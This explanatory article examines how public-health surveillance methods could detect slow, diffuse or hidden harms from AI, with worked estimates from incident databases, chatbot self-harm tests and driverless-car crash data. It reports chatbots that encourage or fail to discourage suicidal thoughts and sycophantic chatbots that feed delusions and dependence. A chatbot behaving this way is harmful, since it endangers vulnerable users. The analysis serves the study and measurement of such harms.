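# Detecting slow or hidden harms from AI with the methods of disease surveillance

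## How disease surveillance works and why slow AI harms are hard to see

Public health surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data on a population's health in order to act on it. It monitors populations rather than individuals. Health departments use it to find outbreaks and follow chronic diseases and injuries, and drug regulators use a version of it to find side effects that appear only after a medicine goes on sale. *Public Health Surveillance*, a course from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), calls it "continued watchfulness" over health problems. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups proposed applying these methods to artificial intelligence (AI). The difficult cases are harms that build up slowly and are spread thinly across millions of people, such as worsened mental illness, lost skills, displaced workers or shifted opinions.

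When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, there is a time, a place and usually a police report. A harm that makes a common condition slightly more common has none of these. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people in a region see a doctor about depression each year, spread evenly over 400 practices, and that heavy chatbot use adds 1 percent, or 1,000 patients. Each practice goes from 250 patients to 252 or 253, a change no doctor could notice, because chance alone typically moves a count of 250 by about 16 (the square root of the count, if cases arise independently). In the regional total, chance variation is only about 316, so someone with all 400 counts could see the extra 1,000 if the number of cases had otherwise stayed steady, which it seldom does.

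### Slow, diffuse and hidden harms

A slow-onset harm builds up over months or years, so no single event marks its start. Dependence on chatbots for company may be an example. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a 2026 commentary, describes emerging evidence that sustained use may go along with loneliness, less socializing and emotional dependence. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since unhappy people may seek out chatbots. Most experiments have been too short to settle the question. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, compare such experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory.

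A diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people, who may not notice it or connect it with AI. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, imagine a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Each applicant knows only about their own refusal, and *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) notes that a person who suffers a harm has no way to know whether it is isolated or part of something larger.

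The victim of a hidden harm does not know that AI was involved. Parikh and colleagues point out that someone who has never opened a chatbot may still have an insurance claim decided by AI, or wait longer in an emergency department because triage software ranked other patients higher. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance documents that include California's and Washington State's, found none in effect that gives a claimant an AI-specific right to learn that AI played a part.

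These categories overlap, and the credit-scoring example could easily belong to all three. AI's role can also go unnoticed when the patient knows about it but nobody records it. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reviewed the records of 215,712 mental health patients and judged that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 of them, or 0.013 percent. The true figure may be higher because chatbot use enters a medical record only if somebody asks about it, as Lee (2026) explains in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean account of the study. *Technological folie à deux*, an article on how chatbots can feed a user's beliefs, recommends that clinicians start asking. It also suggests that the same mechanism probably affects the general population in subtler ways, where there is no clinician to ask about it.

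### The parts of a surveillance system

Two CDC guides explain how surveillance systems work and how to evaluate them: *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues, 2001) and *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, 2004).

A surveillance system begins with a case definition, a written rule for deciding whether a person or event counts as a case. The rule can combine symptoms, laboratory results, behavior, and time and place, and it often grades cases by certainty as confirmed, probable, or suspected. Without a shared rule, two hospitals that report ten cases each may be counting different things. A definition for an AI harm must also state what link to AI is enough for a case to count.

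Next comes a source of data, and health departments have several ways of getting it:

- **Passive reporting.** The department waits for doctors and laboratories to send cases in. It is cheap, and it misses whatever nobody thinks to report.
- **Active searching.** Staff contact doctors and ask. When health workers in Kentucky did this for hepatitis A in 1983, they spent about $4,300 and found nine cases that passive reporting would have missed. By treating those patients' contacts they prevented an estimated seven more.
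- **Syndromic signals.** These are early traces of illness that analysts count before any doctor has confirmed a case, such as complaints in emergency departments, drugstore purchases or absences from school.
- **Sentinel sites.** A few hand-picked clinics or other places report in detail, and analysts use them to learn about a wider population. According to *Surveillance*, a chapter in an Oregon State University textbook, departments choose this when passive reports are too poor and active searching everywhere would cost too much.

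Analysts then need a baseline, the count they would expect if nothing new were happening. Its quality depends on how long the record is and how much the count normally varies. If analysts keep recalculating the baseline from recent months, they can miss a harm that grows by a fraction of a percent each month, because the baseline rises with it.

An alarm rule sets how far above the baseline a count must rise before anyone looks into it. A lower threshold catches more real outbreaks but wastes more staff time on false alarms.

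An alarm only starts an investigation. Buehler and colleagues stress that a statistical deviation is not enough to define an outbreak, and that confirming one is a judgment based on the severity of the condition, past experience with it and whether anything can be done. Investigators usually begin by looking for artifacts. A new diagnostic test, a change in how doctors report or heightened awareness can raise a count even if the disease has not become more common. A month of newspaper stories about chatbots and delusions could likewise raise a count of AI-associated psychosis (a descriptive label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that chatbot use appears to have started or worsened).

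The last step is the response, such as a recall, a warning to doctors, or a vaccination campaign. In *Syndromic Surveillance*, a review of systems in several countries, Getsova and Rangelova (2026) stress that catching a signal early does little good where the authorities lack the organization or money to act on it. A health department can close a restaurant but has no comparable power over a chatbot, and it is often unclear who would act on an AI harm.

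### Measuring performance

A few ratios describe how well any alarm works. One such alarm is the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) describes an independent test of it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The counts below are approximate and come from the rates in that test.

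| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 842 | 6,104 | 6,946 |
| No alarm | 1,710 | 29,799 | 31,509 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system detects, here 842 of 2,552, or 33 percent. Specificity is the share of non-cases in which it raises no alarm, here 29,799 of 35,903, or 83 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-cases in which it does raise an alarm, here the remaining 17 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 842 of 6,946, or 12 percent, about one in eight. It is so low partly because stays without sepsis outnumbered those with it by fourteen to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produced far more false alarms than true ones.

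The same ratios apply to outbreaks, with weeks in place of hospital stays and real outbreaks in place of sepsis. Sensitivity is then the share of outbreaks that the system catches.

Sensitivity is hard to measure because it depends on the cases that the system missed. The Michigan researchers could count those from hospital records. German and colleagues suggest medical records, disease registries, or statistical estimates from the overlap between two independent sources, but many AI harms have no registry. German and colleagues also argue that a system can be useful without high sensitivity, as long as its sensitivity stays about the same over time. If it always catches 10 percent of cases, then 100 reports one year and 200 the next mean that the number of cases has doubled. But if publicity raises the share from 10 to 20 percent, reports double even though the number of cases hasn't changed.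 AI is in the news so much that it is hard to assume constant sensitivity.

### Does the analogy hold?

Disease counts have always been incomplete and skewed, and surveillance methods are designed to work with such counts. This is the main argument for applying them to AI harms. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, observe that reports of AI incidents can rise because each use has become more harmful, because there is more use, or because people have become readier to report. Health agencies face the same problem whenever a disease makes headlines. Their tools include corrections for late reports and rates in place of raw counts, though rates require a measure of exposure, the opportunity for harm. Mengesha and colleagues compare AI directly with pathogens, since both act on populations of unknown size, through exposures that are hard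 to measure, with patchy reporting. Abraham and colleagues also draw on public health's caution about missing reports when they class an AI harm with no recorded incidents as having "no evidenced occurrence", which leaves open the possibility that it is happening unseen.

German and colleagues include chronic diseases, injuries, toxic exposures and unhealthy behavior in surveillance, as well as infections. They advise that when illness appears long after its cause, fast data on exposure may be more useful than fast data on cases. Their example is lead, which public health workers look for in the blood of children without symptoms. Monitoring drug side effects is another model, and the 2026 article *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register where professionals, users and families could report bad reactions to chatbots.

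Pooling data across sites has also exposed AI failures that no single site could detect alone. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* describes a program that checked chest X-rays for pneumonia. Researchers trained it on images from two hospital systems. It scored 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from a third, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The program had partly learned to recognize which hospital an image came from, which helped it predict pneumonia because 34 percent of the images at one hospital system showed the disease, compared with about 1 percent at the other. Either hospital system would have had little reason to worry if it had checked only its own results. However, this was a research study, not a standing surveillance system.

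There are substantial objections to applying these methods to AI. AI harm is not contagious in the usual sense, and outbreak detection relies heavily on cases that cluster in time and place. According to Parikh and colleagues, a single model update can change what millions of people are exposed to, wherever they live. There may be no geographic cluster to find and no unexposed area nearby for comparison. Some of the logic still applies, however. AI's influence does pass between people through social networks, and hospitals that install the same flawed software resemble households that bought food from the same contaminated batch.

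There is also no laboratory test for whether a chatbot made someone's depression worse. In Minnesota, health officials who typed the molecular strains of a dangerous *E. coli* found outbreaks they would otherwise have missed, because typing showed which scattered cases belonged together. Health workers can sometimes manage without laboratories. They detect possible polio cases by looking for sudden limp paralysis, which works because such paralysis is uncommon, serious and fairly specific to polio. Loneliness and low mood, by contrast, are common and have many possible causes.

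The agent itself also changes with each model update, so last year's findings may describe a product that no longer exists. Influenza changes too, so surveillance programs collect samples every year and sequence the virus's genes. A clinic has no equivalent way to find out which version of a chatbot a patient was using, though the company that runs it may well know. Chatbots also adapt to each user, so two people with the same daily habit may have quite different exposures. AI can help some people and harm others, or do both to the same person. Parikh and colleagues think moderate use might be beneficial and extreme use harmful, in which case an average across all users could hide both effects.

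Abraham and colleagues have partly tested the analogy. They built a statistical pipeline modeled on public health methods, applied it to AI incidents, and judged it and others like it inadequate for determining risk. They recommend that experts study the output and then declare what phase a harm is in, from rare to endemic. Their main trial was on self-driving cars, where they could check the incident data against the collision reports California requires from companies. Slow harms like loneliness have no comparable check, and how far to trust the experts' judgment there is an open question.

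## Defining a case and counting who was exposed

The number of harm reports that reach a database is exposure multiplied by the harm per unit of exposure and by the chance that somebody reports a harm. Suppose a million people use a chatbot, it harms one in 1,000 of them, and one in 100 of those harmed reports it. The database receives 10 reports. If it receives 40 the next year, the chatbot may have four times as many users, it may have become four times as harmful, or a television program may have made people four times as likely to report harm. The count alone cannot show which of these happened. Mengesha and colleagues start from this problem, as do Abraham and colleagues.

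Reported crashes of driverless cars in the US nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, because the cars drove much more. Regulators require operators to report certain crashes, so the chance of a report is high and fairly steady. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is partly guesswork, because they scaled it up from the figures of Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49 and 68 percent. With either estimate alone, the rate would still have fallen, to about 4.4 or 7.5.

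Reporting can change just as sharply. In 2017 New Zealand's drug-buying agency moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) counted the side-effect reports that reached the national monitoring center. These averaged about 6 a month before any news coverage, about 25 during newspaper coverage in early 2018, and 79 during a run of television items later that year. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24. The drug was the same throughout. The researchers suspect a nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects blame the medicine for common symptoms. They also think the coverage made patients more anxious, so it may have increased the harm as well as the reporting. The three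 quantities are therefore not fully independent.

All of this assumes that the case definition stays the same. In January 1993 the CDC widened its definition of AIDS to include people with HIV who had very low immune-cell counts or any of three additional illnesses. Reported US cases rose 111 percent, from 49,016 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993, according to CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults*. Cases that met the old definition fell by 2 percent. CDC attributed the increase mainly to a backlog of people diagnosed in earlier years. The 2 percent fall is uncertain, because health departments may not have reported an illness from the old list if they had already reported the patient under the new definition.

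AI companies have no common definition of a case. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a background paper for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and advocates, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) list what the industry has yet to agree on, including how to identify suicidal thoughts and what counts as an appropriate reply. Each company measures its systems against its own rubric, so its rate of bad replies can change because it rewrote the rubric. Nor can anyone safely compare rates across companies.

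### Monitoring questions

Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts fix these choices in advance by writing a monitoring question with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (whatever exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. The question takes the form "among these subjects that have this opportunity, how many risk events occur per period?" Subject and opportunity together determine the exposure, which is the denominator of the rate. The format is adapted from one that doctors use to frame clinical questions.

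Measuring the same harm against different kinds of exposure can answer different legitimate questions and may show opposite trends. For investment scams that use deepfakes (AI-generated video, images or voices), an analyst could define exposure as the number of US adults who use the internet, about 249 million, or as the number of scam attempts. The number of internet users has barely changed since 2023, while scam attempts, which nobody records, are probably rising fast. If the number of victims grows by half, harm per exposure also grows by about half on the first definition but may fall on the second. Mengesha and colleagues consider attempts the meaningful measure, although they are hard to count. Abraham and colleagues' denominator for deepfakes was the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, with each bookmark losing half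 its weight after two years. This is at best a rough guide to how many deepfakes are in circulation.

A question can also be too narrow. An analyst who searched an incident database for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would find few exact matches and many near misses, such as cases involving adults or attempted suicides. A high ratio of near misses to exact matches suggests that the analyst should widen the question.

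The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods and grades each estimate by the evidence behind it. At tier 1, the number comes directly from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. At tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources and proxies. At tier 3, no usable data exist and experts give a plausible range. At tier 4, the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100, so the analyst declines to give an estimate, which Mengesha and colleagues call principled abstention. The overall result takes the grade of its weaker estimate. The driverless-car result gets only medium confidence because the mileage is tier 2, even though the crash count is tier 1.

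Abstention is a finding too, because it shows which data are missing. Mengesha and colleagues abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. In their data, breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by about 40 percent. They suspect the fall had more to do with who contributed data than with the attacks, and nobody has a count of failed attacks. They also abstained on wrongful arrests that followed facial-recognition errors, because the public record contains only a few such cases a year and there is no systematic tally of how often state and local police run the searches.

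Where the evidence is good enough, the two trends place the question in one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

An escalating harm needs an urgent response. A concentrating harm affects fewer people but more severely, so it needs measures aimed at that group. A mitigating trajectory suggests that safeguards are working and need monitoring, and a receding one may need no further action. These categories don't measure total harm, which is exposure multiplied by harm per exposure. If exposure triples while harm per exposure halves, the trajectory is mitigating, but total harm rises by 50 percent.

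### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example in Mengesha and colleagues concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In how many of these, per calendar year, does the chatbot encourage such thoughts or fail to discourage them? The example compares 2024 with 2025. No authoritative count exists, so the estimate is tier 2. It has four steps:

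1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. Roughly 18 percent were in the US.
2. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75 to 60 percent. Dividing by that share gives the weekly US users of all chatbots, which rose from 34 million to 243 million.
3. About 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Applying this to all US chatbot users gives the exposure, 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
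4. From test results in the same document, Mengesha and colleagues put the share of undesired replies at 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. Multiplying exposure by these shares gives the harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exposure (conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harm (conversations with an undesired reply) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
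| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Harm per exposure fell to about 56% of its earlier level, while total harm grew by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trajectory as mitigating, with medium confidence. By contrast, one of the incident databases they searched, which draws on news stories, held one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

The calculation applies the 0.15 percent figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025, to every chatbot in every month of both years. Doubling the figure would double all four totals but leave the ratios between them unchanged. The threefold rise in exposure therefore reflects only growth in the number of users, and the estimate would miss any tendency of people in distress to take up chatbots faster or slower than everyone else. The estimate also counts several such conversations by one user in a week as one, and may count a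 conversation that runs into a second week twice.

The fall in harm per exposure comes entirely from OpenAI's tests, which are a weak basis for the totals. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw bad replies, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic." If chatbots handle ordinary conversations about suicide much better than these, the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are far too high. OpenAI also counts a reply as undesired if it does not fully meet the company's guidelines, which is a broader category than encouraging suicidal thoughts or failing to discourage them.

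The evidence supports the direction of the trend better than its size. OpenAI estimated that the October update had cut undesired replies about self-harm in live traffic by 65 percent, close to the assumed drop from 20 to 8 percent. But clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found only 52 percent fewer undesired answers, while the calculation assumes a fall from 60 to 8 percent, an 87 percent reduction. If the clinicians' figure applied from August onward, harm per exposure in 2025 would be about 0.7 of its 2024 level, and total harm would have roughly doubled. The 60 percent rate for early 2024 is also an assumption, because there were no test results for models before GPT-4o.

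The most doubtful step is extending one company's figures to the whole industry. It became more doubtful over the period as ChatGPT's share of users shrank, and by May 2026 Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. Another company's results show how much the choice of test affects the answer. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that its Opus 4.5 model failed to reply appropriately to 1.4 percent of single messages that showed clear risk, in 14 percent of longer test conversations, and 9 percent of the time when it took over real conversations that older models had begun. An earlier model, Opus 4.1, had failed 2.8, 44 and 64 percent of the time on the same three tests. Anthropic's models therefore improved, as OpenAI's did, but by a factor of two, three or seven depending on the test. Services that offer AI characters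 may differ too, because they are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the publicized suicides, and their characters tend to agree with users.

Annual totals also obscure the drop in harmful conversations in late 2025. On the same assumptions, there were about 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024, about 600,000 in July 2025, and about 130,000 in December 2025. The drop after July came from a steep fall in the assumed share of undesired replies. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a spike and reversal within a period as a steady change. Here, the estimated total rises even though the method's own inputs imply that monthly harm fell by almost four-fifths from July to December.

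They ran a simulation to allow for error in the four totals. They gave each harm total an uncertainty factor of roughly 2, meaning that the true number has a 95 percent chance of lying between half and twice the estimate, and each exposure total a factor of 1.5. A program drew many random sets of the four totals and classified each one, counting it as unclassifiable if either trend was within about 5 percent of flat. With these inputs, about 82 percent of the sets came out as mitigating and 14 percent as escalating. A final adjustment penalized this disagreement. It took the difference between the two shares, 68 percentage points, split it between mitigating and escalating in proportion to their original shares, and counted the rest as unclassifiable. The published weights are 58.6 percent mitigating, 31.6 percent unclassifiable and 9.8 percent escalating.

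These weights depend on the chosen uncertainty factors, and Mengesha and colleagues give no formal error model for them. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although harm in this case is exposure multiplied by a share of bad replies. An error in the number of users would change both by the same proportion and cancel out of the ratio, so the simulation overstates the uncertainty in that respect. But a factor of 2 may understate the uncertainty in harm if the tests are as unrepresentative as OpenAI says.

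The 5 percent band is a problem for slow-onset harms. If harm per exposure rose by 3 percent a year, every year-to-year comparison would come out flat, though after ten years the rate would be a third higher. Comparing years further apart would reveal the rise if the measurements had stayed the same. Company data may not meet this condition, as OpenAI warned in 2025 that its future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50 percent improvement in safe replies in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it gives no absolute rate and no new estimate of how many users were in crisis, so it can't be used to extend the calculation to 2026.

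### Personal and ambient exposure

Everyone in the self-harm example chose to open a chatbot, which Parikh and colleagues call personal exposure. They distinguish it from ambient exposure, which comes from AI that affects people whether or not they choose to use it, for instance by ranking their search results or selecting their news. The terms come from air pollution research, where ambient exposure is the concentration of a pollutant in the shared air and personal exposure is the amount one individual takes in, which varies with location, behavior and physiology.

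Personal and ambient exposure need different denominators. Surveys and usage logs can measure personal exposure in users, hours or conversations. For ambient exposure, an institution usually holds the useful number, such as how many claims an insurer's software decided or how many patients a hospital's software ranked. Parikh and colleagues suggest regulation for ambient exposure and education for personal exposure. They concede that the line between the two is blurred, since someone scrolling through health posts has chosen to scroll, but an algorithm selects which posts appear.

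To measure personal exposure in the US, Parikh and colleagues use a 2025 survey of 1,163 adults, 57 percent of whom used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Daily use was 20 to 21 percent among college-educated adults and 8 percent among those without a college education. Among adults who had not finished high school, 73 percent rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Use for health followed a different pattern, at 17 percent overall but 30 percent among Black adults, 16 percent among White adults and 9 percent among Hispanic adults, though these subgroups were small. A researcher who knew only how much each group used AI overall could easily misjudge which group would show effects on health first.

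Similar percentages can also describe different exposures. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* also reports 57 percent, from a Census Bureau survey of June 2025, but that is the share of adults who said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. Windows Report's *AI Goes Mainstream as 49% of U.S. Adults Use Chatbots* cites a Pew survey in which 49 percent of US adults used chatbots, up from 33 percent a year earlier. None of these figures measures how heavily people use AI. In the Brookings survey that Parikh and colleagues used, 40 percent of respondents had increased their use over the past year. NORC, which ran that survey, found in its *AI Adoption Report* (2025) that growth between April and August 2025 came from people moving from no use to daily use. In a count of users, a new daily user has the same weight as someone who tried a chatbot once.

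AI companies' records of use are far more detailed than any survey, but they cover only the people who use their products. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on such records to studying the effects of smoking with data on cigarette buyers alone. If, say, 10 percent of a chatbot's heavy users became depressed in a year, the company could not tell from its records alone whether that was high or low, because it would also need the rate among similar people who did not use the chatbot.

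Surveys reach non-users, but respondents tend to misjudge their own digital habits. A bigger gap is that no nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes, so researchers can describe who uses AI but can't tell whether users are better or worse off. Parikh and colleagues want researchers to ask about AI routinely in population health studies, as they already do about diet and exercise, and to check the answers against usage data from people's phones. The questions would have to cover which tools people use, how often, for what purpose and how much they depend on them, because two users may have very different exposure.

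## Incident reports and what they miss

Surveys and usage logs can supply a denominator. For the count of harms, researchers mostly rely on incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI harms. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to build, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). When Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to harm.

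### How a case gets into a database

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it describes a distinct incident. Most submissions are news articles. Of the 5,866 submissions the database had received, 84 percent came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read about incidents. An incident therefore usually enters the database only if a journalist writes about it and one of a small group of readers notices the article.

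The OECD monitor collects reports of AI incidents from the news automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and irrelevant items, first from a summary and then article by article. About 10 a day remain according to one figure in the document, and 30 according to another. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days and probably treats later ones as a separate event. This works tolerably for a car crash, but if a death leads to a lawsuit a year later, the monitor will probably record the two as unrelated events.

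The errors can be large. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for chatbots and self-harm in the US, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Most were duplicates or general articles, and removing them left only the cases mentioned earlier, one for 2024 and three for 2025. For the AI Incident Database, a language model's estimate of the number of people or conversations harmed rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries account for nearly all of the increase. One describes OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other describes an assessment of chatbot characters that promote self-harm.

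The OECD counts a "series of events" as an incident, so its definition allows for slow harms, but they drop out before anyone applies it. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognize AI's part in it, record it and disclose it, and then the report must be picked up for the database and judged relevant. If half of the cases that reached each filter passed it (an invented figure), one in 64 would enter the database. A robotaxi collision with a pedestrian on a city street passes nearly every filter. A student's gradual loss of the ability to write without help probably fails the first one, and it gives journalists no single event to report.

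*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, draws on both databases and a third. It warns that dependence, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems seldom produce a reportable event. Every case reached the databases through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, so the study contains no child's own account. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

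*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, describes two biases in the AI Incident Database that change over time, which makes trends harder to read than a constant bias would. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but each incident becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The proposal suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, the number of reports of a harm could fall even as the harm grows.

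### A test against compulsory reports

In their self-driving trial, Abraham and colleagues compared 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database, dating from July 2014 to February 2025, with the collision reports that California requires companies to file within ten days.

Their method makes three corrections. The first dates incidents by when they happened rather than when they were reported, and estimates how many recent ones are still missing (nowcasting). Reporting delays averaged 170 days, but the curve the researchers fitted has a median of about 17, so a minority of very late reports must account for the high average. The second divides incidents by exposure, here miles driven. The third uses Google searches to remove the effect of publicity. The researchers could apply only part of this method to cars. They had mileage only for December 2020 to November 2024, so most of the phases described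 below rest on raw counts, and they judged bursts of press coverage too brief to need correction.

Rules then assign each month to one of six phases, based on the month's level relative to the average and its trend over three months. The phases are borrowed from the way health agencies describe epidemics.

| Phase | Intended meaning | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incident on record | Count of zero |
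| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents, an early warning | Low and rising |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use | Rising from any other level |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A persistently high rate | High and not rising |
| Endemic, mitigated | A lower rate that safeguards help contain | Middling and not rising |
| Rare, mitigated | Few, minor incidents under effective safeguards | Low and not rising |

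The rules don't use any information about safeguards, so "mitigated" means only that the count is neither high nor rising. When counts are small, the labels also depend heavily on the threshold for "high". A month with a single incident is about 0.44 standard deviations above the average, so it can be endemic and unmitigated with a threshold of 0.3 but is mitigated with a threshold of 0.5. Switching between these thresholds changes the labels of 26 of the 128 months. Abraham and colleagues state a threshold of 0.3, but their published results match 0.5.

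The monthly counts from the database and the collision reports were only weakly correlated. The correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no linear relationship. Late reporting does not explain this, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which could easily be chance.

The researchers also applied the phase rules to each series separately. The phases agreed in 15.3 percent of months. Some agreement would occur by luck, and from how often each phase appears in each series they calculated that luck alone would produce 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

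kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In months, the result amounts to about 13 matches where luck would give 8. (Abraham and colleagues count 85 months of overlap, though the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.)

Much of the failure comes from months in which the database had no incidents. These made up 54 percent of the months compared, and California had at least one collision in every month, so the two could not have agreed in those months. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the database, because its incidents come from many places and include Tesla cars with a human driver in charge, while California's reports cover only companies testing in that state.

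Cruise suspended its self-driving car service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In California's reports, its collisions then fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, however, there were slightly more self-driving incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The difference could easily be due to chance, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to press coverage of the suspension. Someone with only the database would not have known that collisions had dropped.

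### What expert readers can recover

Abraham and colleagues recommend leaving the judgment to experts, and they tried this themselves. They excluded the Tesla cases, focused on California, and assumed that no company would knowingly make its cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents would depend mainly on miles driven. They then read the reports for signs that deployment had changed. Three events stood out: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 that showed a second company had arrived, and the October 2023 accident that led to Cruise's removal.

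The researchers say that this reading recovers two of the most important boundaries in the collision data, which the statistics had missed. The match is loose, because the nearest breaks their program found in California's reports, in December 2021 and August 2023, came six months and two months before the events they picked. The researchers, who had analyzed the collision reports, also did the reading themselves instead of using an independent panel. They acknowledge that they identified changes in how much the cars drove, not in how dangerous each car was.

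Still, a report can include details that a count leaves out, such as which company was involved and where. Experts would have less information about slow harms. There may be no reports to read, and the assumption about companies' motives is less likely to hold for chatbots, since a company may profit from the heavy use that does the damage.

### Deepfakes and the GitHub denominator

Abraham and colleagues' second case covers 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, with no official count to check them against. Until early 2022, there was less than one incident roughly every three months. After that, the average was 6.5 a month.

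The researchers raised the counts for the last four months by up to five times to allow for late reports. They then fitted a model that predicts each month's count from Google searches for "deepfake", a smooth curve over time, and the index of GitHub bookmarks ("stars") they used to measure exposure. They called the gap between the actual and predicted counts excess risk. A program that searches for lasting shifts in a series found the decisive one in March 2022. Over the remaining 43 months of data, excess risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean of the whole series. They concluded that deepfake harm had gone from dormant to endemic and stayed endemic.

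The star index contributes less to this result than it seems to. With *t* for time, the model is:

log(expected incidents) = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·*t*² + *d*·searches + log(stars)

The values of *a*, *b* and *c* are chosen to fit the data. If the logarithm of the star index followed a smooth curve of the same form, different values of *a*, *b* and *c* could cancel it exactly, and the predictions would be the same as with no star index. Only irregular movements in the index can therefore affect the outcome. Abraham and colleagues argue that the result is robust because it holds when bookmarks lose half their weight after 6, 12 or 24 months. That is weak evidence that bookmarks measure exposure, because the fit would cancel much of any smooth index.

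The date is also less certain. In the same check, the main break falls in February 2022 with the two shorter half-lives and in September 2021 with the 24-month half-life. The main analysis also uses a 24-month half-life, but there the break falls in March 2022. The researchers link the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but their own list of tools associates Roop with a viral explosion in 2023.

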